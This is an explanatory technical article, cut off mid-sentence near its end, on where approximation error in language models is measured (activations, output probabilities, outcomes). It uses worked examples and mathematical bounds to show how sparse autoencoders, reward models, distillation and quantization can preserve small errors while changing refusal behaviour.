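# Where to measure errors in AI alignment: representations, outputs or outcomes

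## Three places where an error in a language model can be measured

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. People who study, train or run one often replace part of it, or part of its training, with an approximation. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model arrives at its answers, replace its internal state with a description they can read. Developers replace people's judgments of its answers with a second model that imitates those judgments. Others copy a large model's behavior into a small one, or store the same model in fewer bits. Each replacement introduces an error, which can be measured inside the model, in the probabilities it computes, or in the results of its answers. These measurements can give different results, which is a problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. An approximation that looks nearly perfect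 on one measure may no longer refuse dangerous requests that the original model refused.

### From a request to its consequences

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get into a former partner's phone. The program cuts the request into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector of numbers per token, the activation. In Llama 3 8B, a mid-sized open model, that vector has 4,096 coordinates. Within a layer, an attention step pulls in information from earlier tokens, a small network then reworks each vector separately, and both add their result to the vector they started from. After the last layer the model converts the final token's activation into a score z for every token in its vocabulary, the logit, and turns the logits into probabilities:

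p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

The program draws a token from this distribution, or takes the most probable one, appends it to the text and runs again. After about a hundred rounds it has produced an answer, which may begin with "I can't help with that" or with step one. The person who reads the answer may or may not then have a way into the phone.

Representation error belongs to the first stage. If ĥ replaces the activation h, the error is the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖²: subtract coordinate by coordinate, square, add up. The raw number depends on the model's units, so researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained,

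FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the mean activation and E an average over many activations. Always guessing the mean scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1. Nothing in the formula depends on what the later layers do with the vector. To find that out, researchers use substitution: they put ĥ in place of h, run the rest of the model and look at the probabilities.

Output error is the difference between two sets of such probabilities. The usual measure is the KL divergence,

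D(p‖q) = Σ_v p(v) ln [p(v) / q(v)]

in units called nats, where p comes from the original model and q from the altered one. It is zero only when the two agree. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, sets two simpler quantities beside it. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences |p(v) − q(v)|, and the flip rate is the share of positions at which the most probable token changes.

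Loss and perplexity are older measures that compare a model with a text rather than with another model. The loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens that came next in the text, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 6 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among six equally likely tokens. Perplexity can stay the same while the KL divergence grows, because better predictions on some tokens can offset worse ones on others. The figures below come from the *Perplexity* page in the documentation of llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on ordinary computers. The page gives both perplexity and KL divergence for Llama 3 8B, whose perplexity is 6.233 at the original 16 bits per weight.

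| Format | Perplexity | Mean KL from the original (nats) | Same most probable token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (q8_0) | 6.234 | 0.0014 | 97.7% |
| 6-bit (q6_K) | 6.253 | 0.0055 | 96.0% |
| 4-bit (q4_K_M) | 6.407 | 0.031 | 91.9% |
| 2-bit (q2_K) | 9.752 | 0.445 | 71.1% |

At 4 bits perplexity has risen by less than 3%, yet about one top-ranked token in twelve is a different token.

Outcome error is the difference in what follows from the output, and its metrics depend on what someone cares about. Safety metrics are mostly rates. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from 2025, reports a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 on requests that break the company's rules, compared with 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. For the 2026 model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also reports over-refusal, the rate at which the model refuses benign requests, because a model that refused everything would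 otherwise look ideal. For coding or mathematics, the natural measure is task success. These metrics are all averages, and an average can hide response flips, which are items whose answer changes category after someone modifies the model. For example, if the modified model stops refusing ten requests and starts refusing ten others, the refusal rate stays the same.

Regret measures the error when a model's output is used to make a choice. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) defines it as the loss from acting on predicted values instead of the true ones. Suppose two answers have true values of 0.5 and 0.6. Estimates of 0.7 and 0.6 are wrong about only the first answer, by 0.2, but they lead to choosing the worse answer, so the regret is 0.1. Estimates of 0.2 and 0.9 are wrong about both answers, by 0.3 each, but they lead to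 choosing the better one, so the regret is zero. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) reports that people commonly select a prediction method by its accuracy before they decide how to act on the predictions. In this example, they would select the method with the higher regret.

### What each method minimizes and what people want from it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation from a few learned directions. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) describes an encoder that turns the activation into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, and a decoder that adds up the directions selected by the nonzero entries. Training minimizes squared error while keeping the list sparse, either through a penalty or through a fixed cap on nonzero entries. Researchers then inspect which texts activate each direction, hoping to find the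 concepts the model uses. They also test SAEs by replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions and measuring the loss, which they often rescale. *Aligned Training* (2026) defines recovered cross-entropy as (H\* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀), where H_orig is the model's normal loss, H\* the loss with reconstructions in place and H₀ the loss with the activations set to zero. The zeroed model is a very weak baseline, so an SAE can score well even when it noticeably worsens the model's predictions. For example, with hypothetical but plausible losses of 3.0 for the normal model, 3.2 with reconstructions and 10.0 with zeroed activations, the SAE recovers 97% of the cross-entropy, although perplexity rises by 22%.

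Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) use an English description where an SAE uses a list of numbers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for low squared error, and the trained NLAs explain 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. Auditors, however, want signs of what a model represents but does not output, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. The reconstruction score does not directly measure this because, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, it compares vectors without checking whether the description is true. In *Evaluating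 and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) even found that some audit scores fell while reconstruction kept improving.

Reward models stand in for human judgment. People compare answers to the same prompt, developers train a model to predict which answer people prefer, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, called the policy, to produce answers that score well. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, write the goal as maximizing E[r_P(x, y)], where r_P is the proxy reward, over prompts x and the policy's own answers y, sometimes with a KL penalty for diverging from a reference policy. Developers want a high ground truth reward, r_G, but cannot compute it. The standard test of a reward model is its ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer highest, which requires only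 people's labels. Reward models fit the three-way division a little awkwardly, because their output is a score and not a distribution over tokens. Ranking accuracy is best read as a measure of the reward model's output error, and the outcome is the true reward of the policy trained with that model.

In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities, usually so that a smaller model that is cheaper to run can do a large one's work. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the objective as the average divergence between student and teacher over the tokens of a model-written answer to a prompt. The divergence can be forward KL, D(teacher‖student), which penalizes the student for missing tokens the teacher would use, or reverse KL, D(student‖teacher), which penalizes it for using tokens the teacher would avoid. Training is on-policy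 if the student writes the answers and off-policy if the teacher does, in which case the student never practices continuing from its own mistakes. Either way, distillation minimizes output error directly, so it works closer to behavior than an SAE does. But users want the teacher's competence and restraint on prompts outside the training set.

Quantization stores a model's weights, and sometimes its activations or its cache of earlier tokens, in fewer bits. This saves memory and makes the model faster, since the hardware must read every weight matrix again for each new token (Jokar, 2026, *Transforms for LLM Quantization*). The usual scheme rounds a group of numbers to an evenly spaced grid whose step depends on the largest of them. With 4 bits and a largest value of 7, the step is 1, and a weight of 0.4 in the same group becomes 0. To choose the rounding, most calibration procedures run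 sample text through the model and minimize ‖XWᵀ − XŴᵀ‖², the squared change in one layer's output, where X holds the activations entering the layer, W its weights and Ŵ the rounded ones. This measures representation error one layer at a time, whereas the person who downloads the model wants the answers the original would have given.

### An example with two coordinates

In a simplified example, the activation is two numbers, (0.1, 5), and the log-odds of refusing the request about the phone are 4 times the first number. (Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of refusing to the probability of complying.) The second number might represent the topic or the language, and it doesn't affect refusal. The log-odds are 0.4, so the model refuses with probability 1 / (1 + e^−0.4), or about 60%.

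If an approximation gets the second coordinate wrong by 0.2, the squared error is 0.04 and the chance of refusal is still 60%. If it instead subtracts 0.2 from the first coordinate, the squared error is again 0.04, which is 0.16% of the activation's squared length of 25.01. But the first coordinate is now −0.1, the log-odds are −0.4, and the chance of refusal is 40%. The KL divergence is 0.599 × 0.4 − 0.401 × 0.4, or about 0.079 nats. If the program samples, refusals per hundred such requests fall from about 60 to about 40. If it always takes the more likely option, they fall from 100 to 0.

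When the first coordinate starts at 1, the same error has very little effect. The log-odds of refusal fall from 4 to 3.2 and its probability falls from 98% to 96%, a KL divergence of about 0.007 nats. Refusal is still the more likely option.

The example resembles what has been measured in real models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) identifies a direction in the small model Qwen3-1.7B for declining to answer when the model lacks the knowledge. Moving an activation along that direction adds roughly proportional amounts to the next-token logits. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that adding refusal directions to activations generally raised refusal rates, strongly in Llama models and only slightly in Gemma models. A real refusal takes more than one token, though, and a model can open with a refusal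 and then comply. The example's divergence of 0.079 nats is similar in size to the median of 0.108 for Felicio's 4-bit models made by simple rounding, although that figure is an average over many tokens and the example has only one.

The 0.16% also calls for some caution, because it is calculated by dividing by squared length, and most of the length here comes from the 5. If every activation had a 5 in that place and the first coordinate varied with a standard deviation of 1, the variance would be 1, and an error of this size on every activation would leave 4% of it unexplained. That figure is 25 times as large for the same error, but neither figure shows that the model has stopped refusing.

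### Direction, inputs and distance from a threshold

Squared error was 0.04 in all three cases, so it does not capture the differences between them. Part of what it leaves out is the direction of the error. Later layers respond strongly to some directions in an activation and hardly at all to others, and an approximation's error can lie in either. Similarly, Lee and colleagues show that when estimates are used to make a decision, whole components of the prediction error can have no effect on the choice. A small error is therefore weak evidence about behavior unless its direction is also known.

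The example also had only one request, whereas reported errors are averages over many texts, so it matters which inputs the errors fall on. In the 4-bit Llama 3 8B of the table, the median change in the probability of the correct next token is −0.02 percentage points, but for one token in a thousand, llama.cpp reports a drop of 56 points or more. Few people would mind such drops in the middle of a film review. Where errors fall also matters for reward models. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that wrong scores on answers the policy is very unlikely to write barely affect training.

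The effect of an error also depends on how close the model already was to a decision threshold. Felicio notes that the most probable token changes only if the shift toward the boundary exceeds the margin between the two leading tokens. In the example, a shift of 0.8 in log-odds exceeds a margin of 0.4 but not a margin of 4. Errors may also be concentrated where margins are small. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites earlier work in which 4-bit quantization reduced confidence disproportionately on items the full model was already unsure about. The number of refusals that an error of a given size eliminates depends on how many requests are that close to the threshold, which a reconstruction score does not measure.

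## Bounds that carry a small error from one measure to the next

A small error inside a model causes only a small change in its output, as long as the layers in between do not amplify the error too much. Similar guarantees limit the effect of weight errors on perplexity, of errors in token probabilities on whole answers, and of errors in estimated values on choices. Each guarantee has conditions, and these are the main difficulty in applying it to a real language model.

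### From activations to output probabilities

A function f is Lipschitz with constant K if ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ K‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs, so no difference between inputs can grow by more than a factor of K. For multiplication by a matrix W, the smallest such K is the spectral norm ‖W‖, the most that W can stretch any vector. ReLU, a common step that sets negative numbers to zero, has K = 1. When one function feeds another, their constants multiply. In a plain network of matrices and ReLUs, putting ĥ in place of the activation h after layer l therefore changes the logits z by at most

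‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ ‖W_L‖ · … · ‖W_{l+1}‖ · ‖h − ĥ‖

*On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) derives the same product for rounded weights. Rounding the weights of layer l shifts its output by at most ‖W_l − Ŵ_l‖ times the length of the incoming activation, and the bound then multiplies that shift by the norms of the later layers.

The step from logits to probabilities loses little. If r is the largest change in any logit minus the smallest, Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded quantities, gives D(p‖q) ≤ r²/8. In the example of the phone request, the harmful error changed the log-odds of refusal by 0.8, so the bound is 0.08 nats, and the true divergence was 0.079. Since r is at most √2 times ‖z − ẑ‖, later layers with a combined constant K guarantee that

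D(p‖q) ≤ K²‖h − ĥ‖² / 4

Squared representation error bounds output error, but K may be enormous. In a transformer, a finite K may not exist, because standard self-attention has no finite constant over all possible inputs. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) modified the architecture to get around this and capped the weight norms during training. Their 145-million-parameter model with a constant below 10 reached 21.2% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy required a bound of 10^264.

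The model with that bound was much more stable than the bound suggests. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation entry was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. The bound is loose because it multiplies the layers' norms, as if each layer stretched vectors most in the same direction as the layer before it. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has norm 10, so the bound is 100, but applying both layers leaves every vector unchanged.

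Instead of using a bound, one can measure how the error accumulates across modules. *Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) splits the relative squared error after each module exactly into a part inherited from earlier modules, a part the module adds, and an interaction term, which is negative when the two partly cancel. The paper applies this to models trained to the same loss with six different algorithms, after rounding their weights and activations to 4 bits. Among the 760-million-parameter models, accuracy after rounding ranged from 46% to 59%. Common measures of extreme values at a single layer had almost no correlation with this accuracy, while the accumulated error correlated strongly. However, measuring the error requires running both the original and the rounded model, and the result holds only for the texts used in that run.

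### The local approximation, in which direction matters

For small errors, calculus gives a much better estimate than the worst case. Write the error as δ = ĥ − h. The divergence is zero at δ = 0 and never negative, so it has a minimum there and its first-order term vanishes. If the logits vary smoothly near h and δ is small enough to ignore cubic terms, what remains is

D(p‖q) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, with F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

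where J holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. An error along an eigenvector of F with eigenvalue λ costs λ‖δ‖²/2 nats. Two errors of the same length can therefore differ in cost by the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and if the later layers ignore some direction entirely, that ratio is infinite.

In the phone example, F has eigenvalue 16p(1 − p) along the first coordinate, where p is the probability of refusal, and 0 along the second. At p = 0.6, the estimated KL divergence from an error of 0.2 along the first coordinate is 0.077 nats, close to the true value of 0.079. At log-odds of 4, where p is 0.982, the estimate is 0.0057 and the true value is 0.0074, so even in this small model the neglected terms account for almost a quarter of the divergence.

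Squared error is a fair guide to the divergence if errors have no preferred direction. The average divergence is then half the mean squared error times the average eigenvalue of F, so halving the squared error halves the average divergence. But a reconstruction objective doesn't make the leftover error random, because that error consists of whatever was hard for the method to represent.

The approximation also explains why a tiny divergence can come with a noticeable change in behavior. Divergence grows with the square of the error, while the probability of a particular event, such as a refusal, generally changes in proportion to the error. If the error shrinks tenfold, the divergence shrinks a hundredfold, but the change in the probability of a refusal shrinks only tenfold.

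### From rounded weights to perplexity

Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, apply the same kind of expansion to a model's weights. Their measure for layer l is the relative squared weight error, t_l² = E‖Ŵ_l − W_l‖² / ‖W_l‖², where the norm runs over all entries of the matrix. When every t_l is small enough,

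E[perplexity after rounding] ≈ original perplexity + Σ_l α_l t_l²

The constant α_l depends on the layer but not on the rounding method. Malinovskii and colleagues estimate it by adding random noise to one layer at a time, at 15 strengths, and fitting the rise in perplexity.

The proof rests on three assumptions:

- The original weights are a local minimum of perplexity, which removes the first-order term. Rounding that is correct on average removes it too.
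- Perplexity has three continuous derivatives near those weights, so the remainder is of order t³.
- The matrix of second derivatives, rescaled by the size of each layer, is close to a multiple of the identity within each layer and to zero between layers. Errors in different layers then do not interact, and within a layer every direction costs the same.

The assumption about second derivatives is the most doubtful. Malinovskii and colleagues checked it on samples of weights from OPT-125M, a small model, because the full matrix of second derivatives for a single attention matrix would have hundreds of billions of entries. The diagonal did dominate in those samples, but the assumption can't hold exactly. Calibration methods such as GPTQ do considerably better than plain rounding by using sample text to steer the rounding error toward harmless directions, which would not help if errors in every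 direction within a layer raised the loss equally. A weaker condition is enough for errors in random directions, because the average increase in loss depends only on the sum of the diagonal entries.

The theorem doesn't specify how small the error must be. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, predicted perplexity stayed close to measured perplexity above about 3 bits per weight and diverged below that. One extra bit roughly halves the rounding error, so it should cut the increase in perplexity by a factor of about four. With one method in the paper, going from 3.25 to 4.26 bits cut the increase from 1.50 to 0.30, a factor of five.

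As Jokar's 2026 survey explains, the guarantee does not extend to the error that many methods minimize, ‖XWᵀ − XŴᵀ‖², which weights the rounding error by the layer's inputs. The theorem contains no term for the inputs, and its error matches the data-weighted one, up to a constant per layer, only if the inputs vary equally in all directions. The usual argument for the data-weighted error covers only a layer's own output. Jokar adds that the theorem covers only rounded weights, not rounded activations.

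In practice, a layer's weight error and output error can differ widely. *QAM-W* (2026) compares them over 96 layers of Mistral 7B. The median ratio of relative output error to relative weight error was 0.57 with GPTQ and 0.95 with AWQ, a method that rescales the weights before rounding. Two layers with equal weight error could differ tenfold in output error. A low calibration loss may well be a good sign, but not because of the linearity theorem.

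### From token probabilities to the chance of an event

Perplexity averages over tokens, while people usually care whether something happens in the answer as a whole, for example whether it contains instructions that work. The chain rule for KL divergence leads from one to the other. Let P and Q be the distributions over whole answers y from the original and the modified model, given a prompt x. Then

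D(P‖Q) = Σ_t E_P[ D( P(· | x, y_<t) ‖ Q(· | x, y_<t) ) ]

where y_<t is the part of the answer before token t. This is an equality, and it does not require tokens to be independent. It does require the average to run over answers that the original model writes, so a divergence measured on encyclopedia articles is only a stand-in. Both models must also sample from these distributions. If they always take the most probable token, one changed token makes the divergence between their answers infinite.

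Pinsker's inequality then limits how far the probability of any event A can move:

|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √(D(P‖Q) / 2)

Suppose the divergence averages 0.001 nats per token. Over 500 tokens it adds up to 0.5 nats. The square root of half that total is 0.5, so the probability of an event may move by up to 50 percentage points. This bound is close to the actual worst case, because a shift from 26% to 74% requires only about 0.50 nats. Once the total reaches 2 nats, or 0.004 per token, the bound is 1 and allows any change in probability. Of the four compressed versions of Llama 3 8B in the llama.cpp figures, only the 8-bit one stays below 0.004 nats per token. Its divergence is 0.0014 nats per token, which gives a bound of 0.59.

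Rare events need much smaller divergences. At 0.000001 nats per token, the total over 500 tokens is 0.0005 nats and Pinsker's inequality allows a change of 1.6 percentage points. An event with an original probability of 0.1% could then reach about 1.7%. A better limit comes from sorting all answers into two groups, those in which the event happens and those in which it does not. Grouping can't increase the divergence, so the original probability a and the new probability b must satisfy

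a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)] ≤ D(P‖Q)

With a = 0.001 and D = 0.0005, the largest possible b is about 0.24%. This bound is seven times tighter than the one from Pinsker's inequality alone, but it still allows about 2,400 events in a million such requests instead of 1,000. Guaranteeing a rate below 0.11% would require a divergence of around 0.00000001 nats per token.

These figures are for a single prompt. If the divergence is averaged over many prompts and one in 10,000 is dangerous, the average could be small even if the divergence on the dangerous prompts is 10,000 times larger. This worst case may be unlikely, but only measuring the divergence on those prompts can rule it out.

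Pinsker's inequality also limits how much the average of any score between 0 and 1 can change. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, instead use the Hellinger distance, whose square is Σ_y (√P(y) − √Q(y))². The average score falls by at most the Hellinger distance. The square of this distance never exceeds 2, even when the KL divergence is infinite because one model never writes something that the other might.

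### From estimates to decisions

Suppose someone chooses among options by their estimated values v̂ and every estimate is within e of the true value v. Let a\* be the best option and â the one with the highest estimate. The regret splits into three differences:

v(a\*) − v(â) = [v(a\*) − v̂(a\*)] + [v̂(a\*) − v̂(â)] + [v̂(â) − v(â)]

The first and last brackets are each at most e, because every estimate is within e of the true value. The middle one is at most zero, because â has the highest estimate. So the regret is at most 2e. It can equal 2e. For example, if the true values are 0.4 and 0.6 and both estimates are 0.5, then e is 0.1 and picking the worse option loses 0.2.

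The same argument covers a policy that maximizes its average proxy reward, even if both rewards include the same penalty for diverging from a reference model. Errors common to all options cancel, so a reward model that scores every answer 5 points too high still ranks the answers correctly. In general, the regret is at most the largest error minus the smallest, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. There is no regret if the best option is more than 2e better than every other option.

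The accuracy must hold everywhere, which is the difficult condition. Tests of reward models report average error, which can be small even when the errors on a few answers are large. If the root-mean-square error over 1,000 candidate answers is 0.01, the score of a single answer could be off by 0.32, and if that error is upward, that answer is the most likely to score highest. A reinforcement-learning policy searches over far more than 1,000 answers.

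### Errors that build up over a sequence

The 2e bound covers a single choice, but a model that writes text or steers a car makes many, and each affects the situations that follow. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings, and training a language model to predict the next token is a special case. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that errors in this setting can grow with the square of the sequence length. If the learner errs with probability ε per step in situations the expert would encounter, and the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, its total loss over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. The bound has two factors of T because the learner might first go wrong at any of the T steps, and may then spend the remaining steps in situations that the recordings never covered.

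For T = 500 and ε = 0.0001, the learner would make 0.05 mistakes on average if someone put it back on the expert's path after every step. The bound allows 25. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example whose formula describes a mistake that persists until another mistake reverses it. The formula gives about 12 wrong outputs in 500, about half the bound. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with continuous actions, such as a robot's movements, the error can grow exponentially with length for a broad class of learning algorithms, and that longer demonstrations do not help.

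Growth is slower when the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. If a wrong action costs at most u once the expert takes over, and ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it gets into, Ross and colleagues prove a bound of uTε. Their algorithm, DAgger, is designed to achieve a low error rate in those situations. It runs the learner, asks the expert what to do at each point the learner reached, adds the answers to the training data and repeats. On-policy distillation follows much the same idea.

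The bound also depends on how the result is scored. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) write the older bound as RTε, where R is the range of the total reward. This is quadratic in T when every step earns its own reward, because then R = T. For a chatbot answer that gets a single score between 0 and 1, R is 1 and the bound is linear. Foster and colleagues then remove the remaining factor of T. If training uses the logarithmic loss, the model uses the same parameters at every step, and the set of possible models contains the expert, the regret for a given number of demonstrations does not depend on episode length. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, regret stayed level or fell slightly as episodes got longer.

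A small student usually cannot represent its teacher exactly, which breaks the condition that the set of models contains the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues, who mention distillation as an example, prove that for any training objective that adds up per-token losses, the student's squared Hellinger distance from the teacher can be larger than the best achievable by a factor proportional to T. Estimators with a constant factor exist but take too much computation to be practical. In *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (November 2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to √T for a simple class of models with two tokens. They also show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm that returns a model from the class can do better in general.

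An example from Jiang and colleagues shows where the factor of T comes from. The correct response is a run of ones for one prompt in T and fair coin flips for all others, but the model has a single parameter for both. Setting it to 0 gives fair coin flips everywhere, which is wrong only for the rare prompt. Maximum likelihood instead sets it to 1, which slightly biases every coin flip, because the rare prompt would otherwise contribute T badly predicted tokens to the loss. When T is 10,000 tokens, the squared Hellinger distance is at most 0.0002 for the setting of 0 and about 0.06 for the setting of 1, which maximum likelihood selects even with unlimited data.

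All of this concerns how close training gets to its target. After training, a developer can measure the student's divergence from the teacher at each token of answers the teacher writes. By the chain rule, these divergences add up to D(teacher‖student) for whole answers, with no further penalty for length.

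## Proofs that a small error in one measure can be large in another

Proofs that a small error in one measure guarantees a small error in another depend on conditions, such as an error limit that holds for every option or a score that cannot exceed a fixed value. For several of these conditions, researchers have constructed examples where the condition fails and one error is tiny while another stays large. One such example is enough to prove that no general guarantee exists without the condition.

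### From outputs back to representations

A bound on how much later layers amplify an error limits the output error that a given activation error can cause. People who retrain or distill a model often want to know the reverse, whether two models that compute nearly the same probabilities also have matching activations. If they do, an interpretability tool built for one model would work on the other.

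If two models give exactly equal probabilities, their final activations differ only by a fixed invertible matrix, under a mild condition called diversity. Let f(x) be one model's final activation for text x and g(y) its output vector for token y, so that the token's logit is f(x)·g(y). Diversity means that the activations and the output vectors spread over all the available dimensions, which is easy to satisfy when there are many more tokens than coordinates. Then f(x) = A f′(x), where f′(x) is the other model's activation and A is the matrix. To see why, compare each token y with a reference token y₀. The log-ratio of their probabilities equals f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)). Enough of these ratios form a system of linear equations with f(x) as its only solution, and f′(x) solves a system with the same ratios.

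Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can assign nearly equal probabilities and still have dissimilar representations. In their construction, all output vectors have the same length, and each activation is closest in direction to the vector of the token the model ranks first. A second model assigns the same output vectors to different tokens and moves each activation along with its top token, keeping the angle between them. Both models always make the same top prediction, but each token has different neighbors in the second model.

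A version with four tokens and two coordinates shows why no matrix can undo this. The first model places token A and its activations to the east, B to the north, C to the west and D to the south. The second swaps B and C. A linear map always sends opposite points to opposite points, and A and C are opposite only in the first model. The best linear map explains just half the variance. If the activations have length 1, the logits on any text are ρ for the top token, −ρ for the token opposite it and 0 for the other two, and the divergence between the models is

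D = ρ(1 − e^−ρ) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^−ρ)

The KL divergence is 0.13 nats at ρ = 3 and 0.00007 nats at ρ = 12, although the activations have not changed. The models' probabilities for the unlikely tokens differ by a factor of e^ρ, which grows with ρ. But KL divergence multiplies the logarithm of that factor, ρ, by a probability that shrinks roughly like e^−ρ, so the product approaches zero. The general proof works the same way. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, lengthening the output vectors from 3 to 18 cut the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related activations, never rose above 0.001.

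They also found reordered clusters when they trained image classifiers with only two coordinates in the final layer on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. In one run the truck images lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, and a canonical correlation of 0.55. But the divergence between them was large, about 1.1 nats, so the finding shows that equally good models can differ internally, not that models with nearly equal probabilities can.

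Models with close output distributions must also have similar activations if the measure of closeness gives unlikely tokens enough weight. Nielsen and colleagues define a log-likelihood variance distance, which rescales each model's log-probabilities by how much they vary and measures how far the difference between the two models' rescaled values is from constant. If this distance is at most ε, their measure of dissimilarity between activations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of coordinates. For Llama 3 8B, which has 4,096 coordinates, the bound would be informative only for ε below about 0.00012. Even the small CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for the bound to apply.

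A follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler measure, the mean squared difference between the two models' centered logits. A small logit distance also guarantees similar activations. KL divergence limits the logit distance only under further conditions. If both models give every token a probability of at least some τ, then

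(logit distance)² ≤ (4 ln²τ / τ) · KL

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the minimum probability τ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.001 nats would still allow a squared logit distance of 23,000. A similar but weaker bound holds if only one of the two models has such a minimum probability.

The same paper tests the effect on distillation using synthetic bird images with 33 species and 33 attributes such as crest color. A linear classifier could identify the attribute from the teacher's activations 92% of the time. For students trained with KL divergence, its accuracy was 6%, barely above chance, even though these students identified the species slightly more accurately than the teacher (93% against 91%). For students trained to match logits, the classifier's accuracy was 72% to 75%. The logit-trained students also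 had a lower KL divergence from the teacher, so the experiment compares training objectives rather than students at equal divergence. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet repeated it with language models.

### A model that fits the data best and chooses worst

If every estimated value is within e of the truth, the option with the highest estimate is at most 2e worse than the best option. But developers usually fit a model to everything it predicts, and the choice may depend on only a small part of that. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that write machine-learning programs and need to predict which of two programs would score higher without spending hours running both. One option is to use a world model to predict what each run would produce, then choose the program with the higher predicted score.

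In their counterexample, a run produces one success bit, which is all that matters, and ten irrelevant bits. Program 1 succeeds with probability 0.8, and each of its irrelevant bits is 1 with probability 0.1. Program 2 succeeds with probability 0.3, and its irrelevant bits are 1 with probability 0.9. The world model has a single rate per program for all eleven bits. Maximum likelihood sets that rate to the average:

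- Program 1: (0.8 + 10 × 0.1) / 11 = 1.8 / 11 ≈ 0.16
- Program 2: (0.3 + 10 × 0.9) / 11 = 9.3 / 11 ≈ 0.85

The world model therefore predicts success far more often for program 2 than for program 1, and an agent that relies on it always picks program 2. The regret is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. More training would not help, because the data are already unlimited and the fit is the best possible. If the same one-rate model were fitted to the success bit alone, it would estimate 0.8 and 0.3, and the agent would pick program 1.

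In general, with d irrelevant bits, the choice is wrong whenever d times the difference in their rates exceeds the difference in success rates. Here a single irrelevant bit is enough, since 0.8 is more than 0.5. Adding more makes the model look better: with 1,000 irrelevant bits, its divergence from the truth is at most 0.0014 nats per bit, but the regret is still 0.5.

The example drops two conditions at once, because the loss covers more than the decision and the set of possible models does not contain the true one. If the success bit had its own rate, maximum likelihood would fit everything correctly. Jiang and colleagues' example of a rare prompt that biases every coin flip also depends on using one parameter for two purposes.

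Lee and colleagues prove a bound for models trained directly to predict which program wins. If the model's average log-loss on the winner is within ε of the lowest achievable, its probability of picking the winner is at most √(2ε) below that of the best possible selector. This does not guarantee a good outcome, because the program that wins more often can have a lower average score. For example, if one program always scores 0.6 and another scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise, the second wins 51% of the time but averages only 0.31.

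In their experiments, a selector trained on 5,000 pairs of executed programs picked the better program in 79.4% of new pairs, while general-purpose language models did so in 53% to 62%. This supports training on the decision but does not test the counterexample, because the general-purpose models had no training on those runs. Their weaker results could be due to that rather than to fitting irrelevant parts of a log.

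### Rare prompts and rare answers

Pinsker's inequality applies to one prompt at a time, so the average divergence over many prompts can be small even when the change on a few of them is large.

Suppose that a modified model is identical to the original except on one prompt in 10,000, where the probability of refusal falls from 99% to 1%. Counting only whether the model refuses, the divergence on that prompt is

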